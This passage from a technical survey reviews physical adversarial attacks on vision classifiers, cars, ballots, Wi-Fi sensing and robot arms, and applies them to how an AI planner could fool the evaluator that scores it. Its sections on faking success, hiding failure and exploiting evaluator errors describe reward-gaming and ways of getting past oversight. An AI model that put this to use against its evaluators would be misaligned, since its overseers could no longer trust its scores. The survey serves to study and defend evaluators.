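A physical attack must also use colours that a printer can make, and averaging over random views does not ensure this. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues faced this problem in *Accessorize to a Crime*, when they printed patterns on eyeglass frames to make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else. They added penalties to the quantity their search minimised, so that it would favour patterns that could exist on real glasses, even if those patterns were somewhat weaker as digital attacks.

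One penalty discourages colours in the design that the printer cannot reproduce. It is zero for a colour on a list of printable colours and large for a colour far from all of them. Eykholt and colleagues used the same penalty for their stickers. Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour errors as one more source of random variation, because they found that even the best commercial 3D printing produced large errors that differed between prints.

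The other penalty grows with the difference in colour between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patterns. Blur, distance and compression wipe out patterns with sharp jumps from pixel to pixel, while a broad patch of colour loses only its edges.

Eykholt and colleagues controlled the shape of the pattern directly, without a smoothness penalty, by allowing changes only inside chosen regions of the sign. They excluded the background because an attacker on the street cannot repaint what is behind a sign. They made some of the regions look like graffiti, which people often see on signs and ignore. They also worked partly from real photographs of signs in different conditions, because simulated transformations can miss physical effects.

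### Why the change usually has to be larger

A physical attack has to work on every input the camera might record of the object, while a digital attack has to work on only one. The linear model from the previous section shows how much harder this is.

Suppose that, for each viewpoint, there is one direction in which changing the object raises the score fastest, and that a change of length $g$ in that direction achieves the attacker's goal from that viewpoint. The attacker wants the same gain from $k$ viewpoints. If every pair of these directions has a cosine similarity of $c$, the shortest change that works has length

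$$g\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

When the directions have nothing in common, $c$ is 0 and a change that works from 100 viewpoints must be ten times as long as one that works from a single viewpoint. When $c$ is 0.25, it must be only about twice as long, and adding more viewpoints never pushes it above twice. Fine patterns have $c$ near 0, because the pixels line up differently when the camera moves slightly. Broad shapes look much the same from neighbouring viewpoints. This helps to explain why attacks designed to work from many viewpoints tend to look like stickers and blotches.

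Athalye and colleagues observed the same trend. Making a picture robust to rotation alone took a smaller change than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Their solid objects needed larger changes than their flat pictures, with an average difference in colour about 100 times as large, though the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. No design could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

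The change can stay small if the region is small. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the 2016 experiment with six pictures, an iPhone and changes of between 2 and 16 per pixel value. The ordinary attacks stopped working once printed. When the attack instead calculated its error from the classifier's predictions on the photographed prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. These pictures did poorly as digital files because they were fitted to the distortions of the printer and the camera. An attacker can also shrink the region by choosing where to intervene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for the camera, which leaves the objects in view untouched. The pattern moves with the camera, so it does not shrink or tilt as the camera approaches a sign.

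A planner's task can be closer to creating an illusion that works from only one viewpoint than to altering the stop sign. The hovering robot hand, for example, had to work from only one. Anyone who relies on changes of viewpoint for protection has to make sure they happen.

### Ballots on paper

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, ran a much larger test of printing. They trained four models to decide whether a voter had filled in the bubble beside a candidate's name. In their scenario, the attacker has compromised a company that prints ballots and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the model counts them as votes. The researchers tried six attacks at six strengths on each model, printing and scanning 1,000 bubbles each time, half blank and half filled, for a total of 144,000 adversarial examples.

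The six attacks limit pixel changes in different ways. One caps the change to each pixel, which encourages small changes everywhere. Another caps the total change, which lets the attacker concentrate it in fewer pixels. A third caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the other three restrict how many pixels may change. For each attack, six election-security experts picked the strongest setting they thought people would not notice, and the researchers used the most common choice. The table shows each model's accuracy at those settings, first on the digital files and then on the scanned prints.

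| Model | Cap on each pixel | Cap on total change | Cap on root of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97.1% | 0% → 98.9% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 94.6% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |
| Linear model | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |

For an attacker adding votes, a model accuracy of 50% often means that the attack has fully succeeded, because the model reads every blank bubble as filled and still reads the filled ones correctly.

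In digital form, the attack with a cap on the root of squares was strongest or tied for strongest on every model, and the per-pixel attack matched it on the two convolutional networks, ResNet-20 and VGG-16. When the attacks were printed, the one with a cap on total change did best on three of the four models. Most of the evidence for this reversal comes from VGG-16, since the winning margin was under two percentage points on ResNet-20 and only 0.2 on CaiT. Printing made the per-pixel attack ineffective on the two convolutional networks but did little to stop it on CaiT, a far larger transformer model.

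The results at other strengths show how much larger a change had to be on paper. For ResNet-20, changing each pixel value in the digital files by at most 4 cut accuracy to 40.4%. On paper, accuracy was still 98.8% with a cap of 32 and fell to 55.6% only with a cap of 64. That cap is sixteen times the digital one and well above the 16 that the experts had judged unnoticeable.

A flatbed-style comparison like this removes most of the variation in lighting, distance and angle, so these losses came almost entirely from the printer, the scanner and one defence. Kamal and colleagues passed every scan through a network trained to remove printing noise before giving it to the models. They also used standard attacks that took no account of printing, and an attacker who designed the noise for the printer, as in the 2024 experiment, might do much better. The researchers could not predict which noise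 would survive. They measured the printed noise's fidelity to the digital original in three ways, and none of the measures tracked how well the attacks worked.

### Wi-Fi signals

Physics also limits attacks on sensors other than cameras. A person moving through a room changes how Wi-Fi signals travel between a transmitter and a receiver, and a trained model can use those changes to recognise an activity, such as walking or boxing, or to identify the person. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, attacked five types of model on four public datasets, with and without constraints meant to keep the interference realistic.

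Real interference cannot change one frequency at one instant without also changing its neighbours. Signals bounce around a room along many paths, so nearby frequencies are related. People and objects move at limited speeds, so the signal changes gradually, and adjacent antennas receive related signals. After each step of the search, the researchers reshaped the interference to respect these three relations and kept its energy within the same limit as before. This reshaping serves roughly the same purpose for radio as the smoothness penalty does for pictures.

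When attackers had full knowledge of the model, unconstrained attacks on activity recognition succeeded 53.5% of the time on one dataset and 75.4% on another, averaged over models and attack strengths. The constraints cut these figures to 27.1% and 19.3%, though results varied widely around the averages. The researchers also looked for a single interference pattern that would work on many recordings, which is closer to what an attacker would need if they couldn't tailor a signal to each movement. The constraints reduced the success rate of these patterns from 59.1% to 30.3% on the first dataset and from 72.3% to 20.5% on the second.

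The results differed for identification, where the attacker had to make the model name a particular wrong person. This seldom worked even without constraints. On one dataset the constraints made little difference, and on the other they raised average success from 2.2% to 5.4%. The constrained attacker could use only interference that was also available to the unconstrained one, so the unconstrained search must have missed attacks that would have worked. It may have missed some in the activity tests too.

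Gopalakrishnan and Hailes altered the recorded data after the receiver had processed it, rather than transmitting anything, and they describe their constraints as a stand-in for a real wireless channel. The ballot study, by contrast, used real paper, but its attacks did not account for it. Against one activity model, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's constraints raised the computing time per recording from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds and lowered the success rate from 98.4% to 30.3%. The extra time would matter to an attacker who has to respond to each movement as it happens, but hardly to one who can prepare the interference in advance.

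## How often do physical attacks succeed on real vehicles and robots?

The experiments with the turtle, the stickered stop sign and the ballots tested single models, and the researchers could read each model's output directly. In a car sold to the public, other software processes that output, and the driver sees only what reaches the dashboard. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on such cars, and most of the attacks had no effect.

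### Hiding signs from four cars

The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs. One recognises both, so the four cars had five functions to attack.

The researchers chose three published attacks that make a sign undetectable, each of which had already worked on models it was not designed for. Carmakers keep their models secret, so the researchers designed each attack on two public detectors and tested whether it carried over to the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove past the altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed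 it. The signs were temporary and not on any map, so the cars could not have looked them up.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs, and the other 28 had no effect. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly tested transfer between research models. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, the one that recognises both stop signs and speed limit signs. That car still read the altered speed limit signs every time.

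The transfer rates reported in the original papers did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, and the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 16. Together, the 84 failed runs are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to cars like these. Wang and colleagues could not easily add more runs, because testing each car already took over two hours and the light would have changed.

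### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

The way the cars store what they detect may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute in every run, and kept it until they reached the place where it had stood. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

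With this kind of memory, one detection is enough for the car to register the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants to fake one needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are $m$ such moments and that success at one has no bearing on the others. If hiding works with probability $p$ at each moment and faking with probability $q$, then

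$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = p^m \qquad P(\text{faked at least once}) = 1 - (1-q)^m$$

The number of moments depends on the car's speed. The test runs began about 50 metres from the sign, just beyond the range at which the cars could detect an unaltered one. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover that distance, and one second was enough for a detection, so 20 moments is a reasonable figure for the tests. At 30 mph a car covers the same distance in less than four seconds.

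| | 20 moments | 4 moments |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 90% chance at each moment | 12% | 66% |
| Faking, 10% chance at each moment | 88% | 34% |

On a slow approach, an attack that hides a sign nine times out of ten therefore usually fails, while one that fakes a sign one time in ten usually succeeds. The low speed of the tests probably made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road.

Earlier papers usually averaged an attack's success over all distances, which hides the distances at which it works poorly. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues reproduced the three hiding attacks with full access to the target models. They measured success at distances from 0 to 30 metres, then estimated how often each attack would hide a stop sign from a car that has this kind of memory and is travelling at 25 to 35 mph.

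| Hiding attack | Average over distances | Estimate with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂, from the group that made the stop-sign stickers, hid the sign almost every time at 20 to 30 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres, where a car that had missed the sign from farther away would very probably detect it. The group behind SIB also designed an attack that fakes signs. Its average success rate across distances was only about a third of the hiding attack's, but with memory its estimated success rate was 87.6%, nearly twice the hiding attack's.

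The assumption of independence exaggerates the difference. Successive views of a sign look alike, so an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance of success would stay the same however long the approach lasted, at 90% for hiding a sign and 10% for faking one. The two successful attacks on the real car suggest strong correlation, because that car stores signs, yet it never detected the stop sign in six slow approaches.

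Memory also cannot fully explain the low success rate. All six attacks on the stop-sign function failed against the only car without memory, and the only car on which any attack succeeded has memory. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably account for much of the rest.

### Printed patches in front of robot arms

Physical attacks on robots have succeeded much more often. The robots in these experiments run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into the robot's next movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) printed a patch 18 centimetres square and stood it in a robot arm's workspace, facing an overhead camera. They had designed the patch using only the opening part of a run, along with information from inside the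 model, such as which parts of the image it weighted most.

The researchers ran each of the arm's two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. The patch therefore removed about five-sixths of the successes on each task. The failure rates with the patch, 88% and 92%, overstate its effect because the arm often failed without it.

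These trials compared the patch with an empty space, so they do not show how much harm any unfamiliar picture would have done, though simulations suggest it would have done some. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary picture with no attack in it raised a robot model's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a random pattern under the objects that simulated robots had to handle, which lowered success by 7 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. The drops on the physical arm were 60 and 50 points, so the patch's design probably caused a good part of them.

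Han and colleagues also attacked a model without seeing inside it, by submitting images and observing the movements it output. Their patches caused failure in 86.0% of runs in a setting labelled "simulated" and 79.3% in one labelled "physical". Both figures come from the same simulator, so they don't measure how much an attack weakens when the patch is printed. The labels refer to the model used to design the patch, which had trained on simulated robots in the first setting and on recordings of real robots in the second. The difference of 6.7 points therefore mostly reflects how well a patch transfers between models.

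*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels in the same way and reports a larger difference. Patches designed on the simulation-trained model cut a related model's success rate in simulation from 98.25% to 5.75%, while patches designed on the other model cut it to 40.25%.

Han and colleagues printed a patch and tested it on a real robot arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put the patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This shows that the effect persists when the patch is printed, but it gives no success rate to compare with the simulated ones.

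### Making a robot do a different task

Stopping a robot from finishing its task is easier than making it do something else. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a printed patch meant to make a real robot arm pick up a watch when it was told to pick up a toy bee. With the patch on the wall, the arm picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch made with an earlier method. Without a patch, the arm picked up the bee every time it was told to, and when told to pick up the watch, it did so in 14 of 15 trials.

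A patch changes the robot's first movements, which then change what its camera records, a problem that a sticker on a stop sign does not have. The earlier method fitted the patch to recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task, but the attacked robot soon reaches positions that are not in the recordings. Ye and colleagues instead ran the robot under the current patch and found the movements the model would make from the positions it reached if given the attacker's instruction. They then adjusted the patch to produce those movements and repeated the process. They concentrated on the point where progress stopped, but kept checking the earlier steps so that new adjustments would not spoil them.

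In simulation, this raised average success from 46.9% to 85.2% for faint changes to the whole image, but only from 46.6% to 53.5% for patches. Fifteen physical trials are too few to confirm the improvement, because a difference at least as large as 8 successes against 4 would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two methods were equally good.

A patch's success in steering a robot can also depend on the exact wording of the robot's instruction. With one simulated model, the patch redirected the robot in 72.8% of runs under the original instruction, but in only 19.6% when Ye and colleagues rephrased the instruction without changing its meaning.

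### Why the robots failed more often than the cars

The robot attackers usually knew far more about their target than the car attackers did. Ye and colleagues had the model's parameters and gradients, and Wang, Han and colleagues had part of that information. The car attackers had none of this information and could not send test images to the cars' models. Ye and colleagues' patches redirected the robot in at most 12% of runs when tested on a variant of the simulated model they were designed for.

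Access to the target model seems to matter less when the attacker only wants the robot to fail. Liu and colleagues designed patches on one robot model and tested them in simulation on four others, using no information about those four. The four models' task success rates fell from between 93% and 99% without a patch to between 24% and 50% with one. The robot models may have more in common with one another than the public sign detectors had with the cars' software.

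A vehicle's memory makes it harder to hide a sign, but the robots had no comparable safeguard. The model that Wang, Han and colleagues attacked chooses each movement from the current image and the instruction, so an earlier correct view of the scene does not help it once the patch has taken effect. A robot also has to get a long series of movements right, so an attacker who wants it to fail needs to cause only one error that it cannot recover from, much as an attacker who fakes a sign needs only one detection. Redirecting the robot to another task is more like hiding a sign, because the attack has to keep working until the robot finishes that task. Wang, Han and colleagues found short tasks with tightly constrained movements the hardest to disrupt, because the robot could correct small deviations in time.

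The robot attackers also had more control over the scene. The arm's camera looked down on a patch that faced it throughout the trial, whereas the cars approached their signs from 50 metres away. Even on a table, the patch's position made a large difference. Liu and colleagues put the same patch under the object the robot had to pick up and at three other places on the table. For one model that the patch had not been designed on, success was about 37% with the patch under the object and between 81% and 91% with it elsewhere.

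They could also choose which part of a task would fail. In tasks with two objects, they moved the patch under the second object. With one version of the patch, the robots completed the whole task in 10 of 300 runs. In 87% of the failed runs, the robots still handled the first object correctly.

The car and robot studies count different things. The 6.67% figure for cars averages over every combination of other people's attacks, most of which failed. The robot figures describe attacks that the researchers invented themselves, on one or two tasks they chose. With 50 trials per condition, the drop from 72% to 12% is far too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence of how often a patch would work on other robots and tasks. The robot figures are best compared with the two successful car combinations, which worked every time.

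### Where in a scene a patch works

A single success rate also depends on where the researchers put the camera. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measure the viewpoints and distances from which a patch works, which they call the patch's operational envelope. They photograph a real scene from many sides, build a three-dimensional model of it, fix the patch to a surface in the model and render new views. They then record which views fool the classifier or detector.

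They checked the method against photographs of physical patches in seven real scenes, and its success rates agreed with the photographs 99.30% of the time. The usual shortcut, stretching and rotating the patch as a flat picture and pasting it into an image, agreed 93.54% of the time. Its errors were worst in close views from the side, where it could predict a high success rate for patches that almost never worked.

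Yuan and Zhang then evaluated existing attacks in 59 scenes of objects and 28 driving scenes. A patch that succeeded from the view it was designed for often failed outside a narrow range of views. In the driving scenes, the range also depended on direction and on the model under attack. Designing a patch for many simulated viewpoints widened the range. The penalties for unprintable colours and sharp edges mainly affected how well the patch would print.

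If a car has memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign needs an envelope that covers the car's whole approach, but one who wants to fake a sign only needs the car to pass through the envelope. A patch with a narrow envelope may therefore be good enough for faking a sign even if it is nearly useless for hiding one.

### From a sticker to a planner

A person who attacks with a sticker has to design it in advance, put it up and leave, whereas a planner can stay in the scene, move things when the first attempt fails and choose when to present its result. The planner also often controls where objects are relative to the camera, which made a large difference in Liu and colleagues' simulations. If it trains on the evaluator's score, it also learns from the situations its own actions produce, a feature Ye and colleagues had to build into their method.

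How an evaluator combines moments determines whether a planner is in the position of someone hiding a sign or someone faking one. If the evaluator rewards an attempt when success appears at any moment, the planner only has to fake success once. If it scores only the final moment, the planner can use the whole attempt to prepare for that moment. If it rejects an attempt when failure appears at any moment, the planner has to hide the failure throughout. This last rule is the safest, but it also rejects some good attempts. If the evaluator wrongly detects failure in 1% of moments, and those errors are independent, it will reject about 18% of good attempts that last 20 moments.

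The planner's main disadvantage is that it may lack access to the evaluator's gradients. Han and colleagues made their patches without gradients, but by default they used about 200,000 queries for each patch. In a separate test, cutting this to about 13,000 lowered the failure rate the patches caused from 100% to 49%. Each query was one image and one instruction, which a computer can process quickly. If each query were a one-minute attempt by a physical arm, 200,000 would take about 140 days without a break. A planner that can practise in a simulator, or on many robots at once, would need much less time.

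## Do ordinary scenes and objects already contain evaluator errors?

The attacks on cars and robots required someone to design, print and place a special pattern. If an evaluator already misjudges some ordinary objects and unaltered photographs, a planner can skip that work and bring about a scene that the evaluator gets wrong.

### Familiar objects in odd poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed computer models of 30 things found on or near roads, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. They showed the pictures to Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier correctly named 83% of the pictures that showed objects in ordinary upright views, compared with 77% of real photographs. When they placed each object at random positions and angles, the classifier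 was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object.

Many of these poses were hard to classify, because an object could be upside down and far from the camera. But a turn of 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the classifier got right was typically enough to cause an error. The researchers also found real photographs online of vehicles in strange poses that the classifier mislabelled.

A pose has six numbers, three for position and three for angle, and a robot arm with seven joints can often control all six. The earlier estimate for such an arm does not apply here, because it was based on each control shifting the pixels in a fixed pattern. Turning a bus over changes many pixels by large amounts, and the pattern of changes differs at every angle.

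Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used even simpler changes, rotating flat pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about a tenth of their size. The table shows the accuracy of standard classifiers with no change, one random change, the worst of ten random changes, and the worst of the 775 combinations of rotation and shift on a regular grid.

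| Pictures | No change | One random | Worst of 10 | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Following the gradient worked worse than trying ten random changes. On ImageNet it lowered accuracy only to 63.1%, because the classifier's error varies so unevenly with angle and position that the search gets stuck. A planner without access to the evaluator's gradients is therefore at little disadvantage here. It can find errors by trial and error, as trained opponents do against game agents, and it may need only ten tries, whereas the robot patches took about 200,000 queries.

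Engstrom and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training classifiers on the worst of ten random changes to each picture, then taking a vote among a classifier's predictions for several altered copies of the picture being classified. This raised worst-case accuracy from 31% to 56% on ImageNet and from 26% to 98% on the digits.

Newer networks make far fewer errors of this kind. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* that EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, failed on only 14.5% of random poses. They then showed rotated objects to people and other models, who had to choose between two labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. About half the objects were in poses that EfficientNet had misclassified. People were right 98.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. The best of five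 networks built only for vision was right 70.1% of the time.

The people did so well partly because they could look for as long as they liked, which averaged two seconds. When they saw each picture for 150 milliseconds or less, their accuracy on rotated objects fell close to that of the vision networks, although they made different mistakes. So a human judge who only glances at an outcome may be easier to fool with an odd pose.

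### Photographs that nobody altered

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong. They downloaded pictures from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, discarded every one that a standard network, ResNet-50, labelled correctly or nearly so, and picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 (about 11%) passed the filter. They kept 80 of these, though they could have kept hundreds more.

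ResNet-50 was bound to do badly on the resulting test, ImageNet-A, because it was used to select the images. But DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, also classified only about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard photographs from the same categories right, and the researchers estimated that people would get about 90% of the ImageNet-A images right.

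Many of the errors came from the background. Classifiers had learned to associate snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Their answers could also change between video frames. They labeled successive frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Good models now classify most of these photographs correctly. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), five newer image encoders (networks that turn a picture into numbers for other models to use) scored between 69.3% and 87.3% on ImageNet-A, and between 73.0% and 82.2% on ObjectNet, a test with difficult backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report an average of 86.6% over six tests, including these two. They found that training changes such as heavier cropping and varied brightness often improved results more on the difficult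 tests than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

A high score on ImageNet-A mostly shows that a new model avoids an old model's mistakes. To find the new model's own mistakes, someone would have to repeat the filtering with newer models.

### Easy questions for the best models of 2026

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find easy, and kept a question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four tries. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The exam's 544 questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants.

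The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with four tries they could solve every family. But they averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

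These error rates are probably higher than the models' rates on easy questions in general, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. The exam also tests answering questions rather than judging an agent's work. Still, such inconsistency would matter in a judge because, as with faking a road sign, a planner that can try many times needs only one error. If an evaluator rejects a failed attempt 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 46% chance of passing at least one of 20 variations of the same failure.

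Running the evaluator several times on each scene and taking a majority vote would remove many errors that appear in only some runs, but it would not correct errors that appear in every run.

Some visual tasks remain harder than this exam. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests models on 24 tasks such as matching shapes, folding, and relating different views of a three-dimensional object. GPT-6 Astra answered 92.6% correctly on the standard version and 80.6% on a version with unfamiliar kinds of examples, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. An evaluator of robot videos needs some of the same skills, because it has to use a flat picture to work out where things are.

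### Why rare errors can still be close by

A good evaluator's errors may be rare and yet lie close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved this for an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Every input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which one. The spheres can have any number of dimensions $n$.

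The researchers trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then searched for errors by moving along the surface of a sphere, so that every point they tried was a legitimate input. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

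Their theorem says how far away errors can be. If a classifier is right on a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere, where $p$ is at least one half, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. For a classifier that is right 99% of the time, this is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. On an ordinary three-dimensional ball, the average distance could be about 1.2 for the same error rate.

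The difference comes from the shape of high-dimensional spheres. Errors are farthest from everything else when they form a single round cap at one pole. On an ordinary ball, a cap that covers 1% of the surface is a small spot. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, wherever the poles are. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore extends to within about 0.10 radii of the equator, so its edge is close to most points.

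The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. But Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that solved the task perfectly, and real pictures are not spread evenly. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59, so geometry does not force errors to be close for these images. Yet a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

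A planner may also be unable to reach a nearby error. The search on the sphere could move in any direction along the surface. An agent that could move in only seven random directions would have to go roughly eight times as far, by the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule of Fawzi and colleagues, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $m$ is the number of directions available. In the example with 1% errors, that distance is about 0.9, well over half the typical distance between two unrelated points.

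### Errors that raise the score

An error is useful to a planner only if it raises the planner's score. Suppose an evaluator gives points when it detects a school bus. Most of the errors that Alcorn and colleagues counted would lower the planner's score, because the classifier misses a bus that is in the picture. The planner would learn to show the bus from the front, which is harmless. Errors that lower the score do harm when the outcome is good, because they push the planner towards something else. Gemini Robotics-ER made such an error when it gave 2 out of 5 to the robot that had opened the drawer as instructed.

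The planner gains when it can get an object labeled as something it is not. Alcorn and colleagues also tested this by searching for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded in 78% of attempts, and a search that estimated the gradient from small test movements succeeded in 92%. But for each object, they tried only the 50 wrong labels that it had produced most often in random poses. The median object produced 240 of the 1,000 possible labels with a confidence above 0.7, so random search would probably have failed to produce most labels with that confidence.

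A second evaluator can help, even if it has many of the same weaknesses. Alcorn and colleagues showed ResNet-50 poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4% of them, but it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 27.7% of those errors. If a planner needed both classifiers to agree on the label it wanted, more than 70% of these poses would have failed, although a planner that searched for poses that fooled both might do better.

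Hendrycks and colleagues collected photographs that produce the kind of error a planner could exploit. Their second test, ImageNet-O, consists of 2,000 pictures of things outside all of a classifier's categories, which ResNet-50 still labeled with confidence. A planner can favor the wrong outcome even when the evaluator ranks the right one higher, because the wrong one is easier to produce. In the case of the hummingbird feeders, suppose an evaluator gives 9 points for a picture of a hummingbird and 8 for a picture of a feeder. A planner that has a 50% chance of finding a bird, and gets nothing otherwise, expects 4.5 points from looking for one and 8 from photographing a feeder.

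People can also raise a classifier's score deliberately and for good reasons. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed surface patterns that make objects easier for a classifier to recognise. Their method was close to the one Athalye and colleagues used for their turtle, but they adjusted each pattern to reduce the classifier's error. They then printed patches with these patterns, taped them to household objects and photographed the objects from many angles.

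| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Model warplane | 67% | 83% |

The gains also held under conditions the designers had not planned for. When Salman and colleagues added blur, noise and other damage to ImageNet pictures, a patch covering 5% of each picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points. In a simulator, a patterned landing pad helped a drone land more reliably, including in bad weather.

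A planner trying to get a high score has almost the same task as these designers. It has to change an object so that the evaluator becomes more confident, and the change has to work through a real camera. The patches improved accuracy because Salman and colleagues always aimed for the true label, but the same calculation works for a false one. The calculation requires gradients, either from the real system or from a simulator that closely imitates it. A planner that can only test changes by trial and error would probably do better to turn and move objects, because it would search over a handful of numbers instead of the thousands of pixels in a patch.

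## Can legal moves in a game produce inputs that defeat a strong agent?

The rules of a game limit a player much as physics limits a planner, so the player can change what its opponent observes only by making legal moves. Researchers have trained programs to find legal moves that make one particular opponent fail. They call this way of playing an adversarial policy and the opponent the victim.

### A frozen opponent is part of the environment

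When two agents learn against each other, each has to adjust to changes in the other. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, avoided this by freezing the victim. Suppose the game is in state $s$, the adversary takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $b$. The rules give a probability $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ that the next state is $s'$. If the victim always chooses $b$ with the same probability $\pi_v(b \mid s)$ in a given state, the adversary faces

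$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The victim's choices become part of how the world responds to the adversary's actions, rather than the choices of a separate player. The adversary can then use ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It needs to play against the victim many times, but it doesn't need access to the victim's weights or gradients.

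Gleave and colleagues considered a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop changing it. A reward model that stays fixed while a planner trains on its scores is part of the planner's environment, just as a frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment.

### Winning by lying down

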